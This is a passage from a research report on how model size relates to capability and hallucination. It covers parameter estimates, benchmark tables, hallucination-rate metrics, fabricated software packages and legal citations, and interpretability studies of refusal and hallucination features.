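The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer but, contrary to what the paper said, raised any negative tier score to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and made the line relating size to score too flat, so high scores produced enormous size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC removed that floor, along with 131 questions that were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, such as questions about researchers who share a name. They do not much trust their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 either, and present it as evidence that the method is unreliable.

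Li replied that he and an AI agent had produced the study in about four days without outside review, and that it "cannot reliably estimate" the size of closed models. The revised version puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, and Claude Fable 5 between 1.1 and 11.2 trillion. The usual error band is a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, and it should be wider above 1 trillion, where Li had few open models of known size to calibrate against. Size can also be estimated from the speed and price at which a company serves a model, but Li says those estimates can also be wrong by a factor of two or more.

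On the revised line, GPT-4o's score corresponds to roughly 390 billion parameters, with a range of about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. If Cringely's ratio is right, the 2Brains model would then have about 2 billion parameters.

### A small core that looks things up

If skills, unlike facts, fit into ever fewer parameters, Andrej Karpathy's "cognitive core" is an obvious design to try. He describes it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*).

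In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke sets out the case for a small model that looks up facts, and then doubts it. He writes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, while a Gemma model 58 times smaller scores about 65%. A model that sorts someone's email doesn't need the parameters that store the order of the kings of England. If an email does mention one of the kings, the model can search for him, which takes far fewer resources than storing the knowledge permanently. A model small enough to run on a phone all day could do jobs that nobody would pay to run a large model for.

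Goedecke argues that a model stripped of concrete cases might lose the ability to reason, since people learn to reason from such cases. Good reasoning may also depend on broad concepts that only large models form. He cites research at Anthropic in which a small model had a pattern of activity for "dog", while a larger one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". He also doubts that there is much demand for small models. They now outperform GPT-3.5, which people once said would be transformative on a phone, but most users still prefer to use a much better model online.

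In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a point close to Goedecke's first when he says that a person with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would in practice be rather foolish.

Li's results bear on the first doubt. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year at a fixed size while knowledge of obscure facts stayed flat, so developers can improve reasoning without adding that kind of knowledge. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised its recall by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and not at all in the most obscure tier. Reasoning therefore seems fairly separate from knowledge of rare facts. But the models that improved at science still had their general knowledge, which the core would lack. Nobody in this debate has produced a model of a few billion parameters that reasons like the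 best large ones and knows almost nothing.

Small models are improving. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score for an open model on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in two years on a broad index of ability. For reasoning, the claim that models are bigger than they need to be is largely right about older models, because a later and much smaller model can often do what they did. The claim is unproven for the best current models. Parameter counts also leave out how much a model writes. A small model that writes ten times as many tokens of reasoning can use as much computation as a model ten times its size.

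### One job or many

The case that models are larger than they need to be is strongest for a single, well-defined job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Oumi's small hallucination detector is another example. Developers can also test such a model on the kinds of input it will receive.

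Even for general chat, the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. Smaller models account for part of that fall and more efficient software for much of the rest. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making harder and more valuable tasks possible.

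Tests that Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model show that the benefit of size depends greatly on the task. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. The first three models in the table have open weights, and the scores are out of 100.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
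|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.3 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private programming tasks) | 51.3 | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 12.9 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 2.9 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 6.0 | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 72.6 |

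On very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scores twelve times as high as Inkling 2 Small. On DeepSWE, however, all six models are within 11 points of one another, so a buyer who looked only at that test might see no reason to pay for the most capable model.

GPT-5.5's results are evidence against attributing that gap to size. GPT-5.5 is probably larger than Ergo, since Li's revised range for it starts at 1.5 trillion parameters, yet Ergo beats it on all five tests. Inkling 2 Small, whose size Amazon does not give, comes within 4 points of GPT-5.5 on every test. Both open models are newer than GPT-5.5, and better training seems to have improved their performance on long tasks more than extra parameters improved GPT-5.5's.

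### Open models and the frontier in late 2026

Open-weight models are the only leading models whose size outsiders can check, and they are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on one index. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

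Other measures show longer delays. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own broad index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch researcher Alexander Barry reports a delay of six to seven months on hacking and other computer-security tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

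The leading open models are themselves very large, so these comparisons are not between small models and large ones. Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Their developers have good reason to save on computation, and because the weights are public, customers who run the models themselves also pay for any excess size. The developers keep building larger models anyway, which suggests that the extra parameters bring some benefit, though it doesn't show that all of them are needed. The sizes of the closed models are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining gap between open and closed models comes from parameters and how much from training.

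## How often current models hallucinate, and whether size matters

In autumn 2026, leading models had hallucination rates between 4% and 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis. A model with a lower rate can still give more false answers than one with a higher rate.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without documents or search. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

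Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the answer counts as not attempted.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main scores are:

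accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. The net score deducts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025.

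A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used leading models' answers to make sure the final set was difficult enough. The results therefore don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

### The autumn 2026 rates

Artificial Analysis published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November and the other three in late October.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
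|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest hallucination rate in the table, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Two invented models show how that can happen. The first answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it gives false answers to an average of 5.9 of the 10 questions it doesn't answer correctly. The second answers 50 correctly and has a rate of 11%, so it gives 5.5 false answers on average. Both give a similar number of false answers, but the first gives 40 more correct answers despite its much higher hallucination rate.

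Fable 5.2, for example, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The 12-point difference means it answers about 12 questions in 100 incorrectly. Those are roughly 57% of the 21 it fails to answer correctly, a hallucination rate almost as bad as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The denominator does not explain the whole gap between developers. At a rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Argon must give fewer than 4 false answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. That is at most a third as many as Fable 5.2 gives. A user who cannot check answers might reasonably prefer Argon, even though Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers, either because it has more knowledge or because it less often withholds answers it could get right.

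Two other results on the leaderboard suggest that size does not determine the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the same parameters at medium and high reasoning effort, but its rate is 4% at medium and 11% at high. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, but it can keep its rate low by declining most of the questions.

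### GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5

In *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2* (originally posted in June as *Bigger models are not the way*), the blogger oshrimpton (2026) used such rates to argue against building larger models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and a hallucination rate of 28%. The rate is 86% for GPT-5.5, which oshrimpton assumes is considerably larger, and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The post concludes that their immense size kept the two larger models from learning to say "I don't know."

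Adding accuracy changes the comparison. In the online discussion of oshrimpton's post, a reader pointed out that Artificial Analysis measured 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5 and 25% for GLM-5.2. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which has a 36% hallucination rate according to the post.

| Out of 100 questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 47 | 57 |
| False | 21 | 19 | 37 |
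| Declined or partly correct | 54 | 34 | 6 |
| False answers as a share of correct and false answers | 46% | 29% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 gives 1.8 times as many false answers as GLM-5.2, not three times as many. But when GLM-5.2 gives an answer, it is more likely to be false than when GPT-5.5 does. Opus 4.8 has a higher hallucination rate than GLM-5.2, yet it gives slightly fewer false answers and nearly twice as many correct ones.

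The claim about size is weaker still. The post itself estimates that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both have 1 to 2 trillion parameters, but their hallucination rates are 86% and 36%. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.2 and has an even higher rate than V4 Pro. Post-training probably explains these differences better than size does, as in Li's test of obscure facts.

The post also describes a programming request that was impossible as stated. GLM-5.2 identified the problem in 12 seconds, while DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for nearly four minutes and then wrote code that could not work. This is only one example, tested on two models.

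Readers of the post raised a subtler problem with comparing hallucination rates. A model that knows a lot fails only on the hardest questions, and those may also be the questions where it is hardest to tell that it doesn't know the answer. Its hallucination rate could then be high even if it would have declined the easier questions that a weaker model fails, had it not known the answers.

The most important figure depends on the use. One reader preferred an answer to check over no answer, which favours GPT-5.5. Another pointed out that no model, however large, contains information about events after its training ended. Accuracy from memory on questions about those events is near zero, so the hallucination rate is almost the same as the share of false answers.

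### Knowing the subject and knowing the details

Separating kinds of error helps show what effect size has. Robertson and colleagues did this with 25 models in KGHaluBench, whose questions come from a knowledge graph, a database that links people, places and works through named relations. One task is to write a 200-word overview of the actor Robin Williams that includes his occupation, place of birth and children. Software compares the answer with a description of Williams to check whether it is about the right subject. If it is, the software then checks the three facts.

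Errors about what the subject is fell from 54.75% among small models to 11.91% among large ones. Errors of detail fell much less. A large model is therefore far less likely to describe a painter as a football club, but its account of the painter's life may still contain mistakes.

The second result may understate the benefit of size, because only answers that pass the first check go on to the second. If a small model fails the first check on most obscure subjects, the second check mainly tests its details about famous ones. A large model passes the first check more often, so more of its tested details are about obscure subjects, where mistakes are more likely.

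The test also counts a missing fact as an error, so some "errors of detail" are omissions rather than false statements. The software agreed with human judges only 79% of the time on whether the answer matched the subject, and 88% of the time on individual facts.

### Impossible requests and imaginary packages

The effect of size is similarly uneven in programming. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were impossible in principle, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in an endless stream. Others referred to software that does not exist, such as dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code.

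| Kind of request | Hallucinations, models up to 7 billion parameters | Hallucinations, models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible software that does not exist | 88% | 61% |

The difference probably arises because a model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, and larger models reason better. A model can't tell from the name dotenv-vault-lite that nobody has published such a package. It would need to have learned what the registry contains, or to detect that it hasn't. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real, including the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, which supplied an installation command, sample code and a security tip. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented details in response to all 22 requests that named nonexistent JavaScript or Rust packages.

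Such mistakes can be dangerous because an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it. When asked about another imaginary package, for cleaning up text that users submit to a website, MiniMax-M3 wrote that it came from Microsoft, which would make a programmer less likely to check.

The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but made up details for 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. Presenting a request as routine work, rather than as a question, raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in results, and the choice of model only 15%.

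Larger models did not always hallucinate less. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters had the same overall hallucination rate. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest overall rate at 23%, ahead of the larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

Dasu and colleagues score strictly, counting a response as a hallucination even if the model warns that a package may not exist before writing code for it. But about two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. The models also have room to be more cautious, since on 91 similar requests that were possible, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses.

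### Errors that build up in long answers

Tests that use short questions can miss a problem that appears when a model writes at length. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The study split each answer into claims, checked whether evidence supported them, and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from beginning to end.

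The table shows results for four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on one set of prompts, LongFact++. The last column, the share of unsupported claims, is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Supported over the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 37% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 52% |
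| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 65% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 75% |

The figures do not support Chakrabarti's broad conclusion, based on the relative rise, that bigger models are less reliable. Even at the end of an answer, the largest model has a lower rate of unsupported claims than any of the smaller ones has over the whole answer. The relative measure also exaggerates the decline, because a model that starts with 63% of its claims unsupported has little room to get worse. The error rate rises by 19 percentage points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 17 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

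On short biographies, the second set, the pattern is stronger. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of unsupported claims rises from about 14% at the start to about 45% at the end. The 1.7-billion-parameter model starts at 90%, so it had much less room to get worse. The overall share of supported claims mostly rises with model size, but not at every step. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-parameter one on these biographies (65% of claims supported against 67%), and worse on subjects taken from real chatbot conversations (37% against 42%).

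To explain the decline, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger reference model reading the same text. For each token *x* that might come next, the disagreement between them is:

δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *r*(*x*)

Here *p* is the probability from the model under study and *r* is the probability from the reference. The average of δ², weighted by the model's own probabilities, splits into two parts:

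average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The average of δ measures how far the two models disagree overall, and the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly that disagreement is spread over the possible tokens. Both parts shrank as the Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the variance shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

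When a model makes its first unsupported claim, its uncertainty and its disagreement with the reference both jump. The uncertainty halves within about a token, while the disagreement takes three to five. The model then continues from the false statement with normal confidence. For example, a biography that gives the wrong birthplace might go on to name a school in that town.

Chakrabarti then tested whether risk causes later errors by changing the model's probabilities for the next token. Wherever the disagreement crossed a set threshold, a program made tokens with an unusually high or low δ less likely, without changing the average δ. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families, with little change in answer length.

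This is good evidence that early word choices cause some later errors, and that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that the smaller model could have avoided those errors by itself. The reference determines which tokens become less likely, so some of its knowledge may pass into the answer even though the average stays fixed. Anyone running the stronger model could also ask it the question directly, and no stronger reference exists for the best model available.

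*PHRBENCH* (2026) studies the same problem by putting a false statement into the prompt before a science or programming question. It reports that larger models in several families lose more accuracy than smaller ones but also correct the false statement more often. Larger models lose more partly because they have more correct answers to lose. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, accuracy fell by 4 points in the smallest model and 8 in the largest, about 15% of the original score in both cases. In the newer Qwen3 family, however, the proportion lost rose with size, from 5% to 19%. Even so, the largest Qwen3 model did slightly better with false statements in its prompts than the smallest did with true ones.

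### OpenAI's own figures

Developers also report error rates for their own models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) used archived copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* to show that OpenAI had briefly changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% before restoring them. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and normal variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical documentation omitted even the number of test questions.

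OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The company reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use, because these conversations are unusually likely to produce hallucinations.

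The choice of conversations also favours new models. Each conversation is in the test because an earlier model got something wrong in it, so a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but different ones, would look better on this set.

Independent testing reported by Artificial Analysis (2026) confirms that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. So Astra did not reduce its false answers merely by declining questions that Sol would have answered correctly.

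Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% or 51%, depending on the test. The two figures are compatible because the tests use different questions, and Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only over those the model failed to answer correctly. Neither figure measures how often Astra will be wrong on a particular user's questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% in November looks worse than the earlier 51%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed test questions that most models could answer, but this probably does not explain much of the rise, because removing a question that a model got right lowers its accuracy without changing its hallucination rate.

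### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted court cases invented by AI to judges, sometimes with serious consequences. Charlotin's database records these incidents, including *Mata v. Avianca*. It cannot show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly.

Suppose courts find 100 filings with invented citations in one year and 200 the next, while the number of filings written with AI rises from 10,000 to 40,000. The rate has halved, from 1% to 0.5%, even though the count has doubled. That rate would still depend on the lawyers' checking as well as the models' accuracy, since lawyers who check their citations can remove false ones before filing.

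The count also depends on which errors people notice. An opposing lawyer can quickly discover that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the argument. Reported errors therefore probably overrepresent invented cases. They are also little help in judging whether size matters, because court records often do not identify which model the lawyer used, let alone its number of parameters.

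## What happens inside a model when it makes something up

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact, stored it but failed to recall it, or guessed when it could have declined to answer. To tell these causes apart, researchers record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, then change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

### Finding a feature and testing it

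At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the hidden state. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that tracks a concept. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to compare averages. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, which averaged (2, 5, 1) after famous names and (2, 1, 4) after invented ones. The difference, (0, 4, −3), is a candidate "famous name" direction. To score a new name, a program multiplies its three numbers by 0, 4 and −3 and adds the results. A name with the state (1, 4, 2) scores 10, and one with (3, 1, 5) scores −11, so the first looks famous and the second invented.

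Comparing averages finds only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a separate network, trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

state ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is its strength for the current token, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises rebuilding errors and the number of strengths above zero, so most strengths are zero. Researchers then label a direction by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

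The label is only a guess. To test it, researchers add the direction to the hidden state while the model is running, and let the model continue:

new state = state + α × *d*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening an "unknown person" feature makes a model decline questions about a celebrity, the feature affects the model's answers rather than just correlating with them. Researchers repeat the test with random directions, because any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt its output.

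### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic used a related method, with 30 million features, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which features strengthened or weakened others when users asked about people.

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku does not connect that name with any sport. Any question in chat format activates features that the researchers labelled "can't answer", which make an apology more likely. Features for unfamiliar names have the same effect. Features related to sport make Haiku more likely to name a sport, but their effect is weaker, so Haiku replies that it cannot find a record of him.

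When the question is about Michael Jordan, the name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku outputs "Basketball".

When the researchers then directly turned up the "known answer" feature in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned it down in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". The default refusal seems to come from post-training, because without the chat format Haiku continued the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

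A natural hallucination shows how this can go wrong. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Haiku declined that question too. Familiarity with Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the refusal even though Haiku had no correct title to offer, so it gave a plausible one.

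The same thing may happen with imaginary software. The name dotenv-vault-lite, for example, is made of familiar programming terms, but nobody has traced what it activates in a model.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions worked only at strengths far above those that occur naturally. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from the prompts where their method had worked, about a quarter of those they tried.

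### Known and unknown entities in open models

Similar features exist in other companies' models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then calculated:

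separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

The best features worked across all four kinds of entity. One responded to real names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another, the "unknown" feature, responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

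Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, certain attention heads copy information about the entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. The "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name, so it affects recall as well as refusal.

They had found these features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline. Post-training therefore seems to connect refusal to a signal of familiarity that the model already learned in pretraining. This would explain why two models of similar size can differ so much in how often they guess.

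### A few neurons linked to hallucination

Researchers at Tsinghua University looked for something smaller than a feature. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, which computes one number and adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state in proportion to it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters each trivia question ten times. For each model they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without declining. They measured each neuron's contribution to the answer:

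contribution = size of what the neuron adds ÷ size of the layer's whole output

They then trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible. It needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and in Gemma 3 4B it used about 35 of roughly 348,000. On trivia questions it was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions it was right 66% to 76% of the time. On questions about things that do not exist, its accuracy was 97% in Llama 3.3 70B but 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

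Gao and colleagues tested what these neurons do by multiplying their outputs by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The effect rose about a quarter faster in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. The researchers call the underlying tendency over-compliance and suggest that making up an answer is one form of it.

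One of their four tests, however, gives the model a text containing false claims and counts the model as over-compliant if it answers from the text. Under definitions that judge an answer against its source, such as Bang's, such an answer is faithful. Suppressing these neurons could therefore make summaries less accurate.

A replication weakened the case further. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that a few neurons can predict false answers in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma closely tracked others that the method had not selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave substantially different sets. The neurons are therefore useful indicators of hallucination, but it does not happen only in them.

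Switching them off also had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons in the same layers were switched off. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so some of the fall might reflect useful caution rather than more false answers, but the effect is too small to be a good basis for a remedy.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

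A model sometimes gives a false answer even though it has the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and kept the questions they always got right. The researchers then asked those questions again with different instructions. The models got 4% to 14% of them wrong, even when the instructions were harmless. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

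Changing the hidden state gave further evidence that the knowledge was in the models. Adding a direction associated with correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions the models had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly.

The models gave 9% to 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the pattern, and the later study also found it in the larger Gemma 2 27B. A system that declines to answer only when the model is uncertain would miss these high-certainty errors.

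Outsiders cannot record the internal activity of the largest models, so the evidence about them comes from their answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For instance, a model might say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

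By these definitions, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Rare facts were mostly stored but harder to recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

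The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. The passages may also have helped the models guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. This may explain why Li found that reasoning barely improved recall of obscure facts, since Li's questions probably include many more facts that the models never stored.

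### Reasoning against learned expectations

Models can also recall two facts separately but fail to use them together. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues published a test built from pairs of similar scientists. Each of its 2,925 questions describes someone who could be either scientist, then adds a fact that rules one out. A simplified example asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. A model that follows the strong association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

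The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. The table shows results with little or no reasoning.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong when it missed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |

Knowing both facts helped every model, but in each row, more than half of the wrong answers still came on questions where the model knew both. Gemini's low error rate deserves some caution because Gemini wrote the questions in an earlier step.

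More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but barely lowered GPT-5.2's and slightly raised Gemini's. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors, so the models could compare the facts once they had them. The difficulty was recalling the right facts and comparing them in the same answer.

A second set has 500 everyday questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. The motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Error rates on the set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Under some definitions, these would count as reasoning errors rather than hallucinations.

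Hu and colleagues offer a theorem in which a model choosing between two associations favors the one that is more common in its training text. However, the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two, which is close to assuming the result. A simple version of the idea also failed their test, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that errors depend on how strongly a person is linked to a particular fact, but they could not measure this in the training text.

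### Predicting a false answer from inside

If a model's activity is different before a false answer than before a true one, a program could detect the difference and block the false answer. Researchers call such a program a probe, and it is usually a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. They score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

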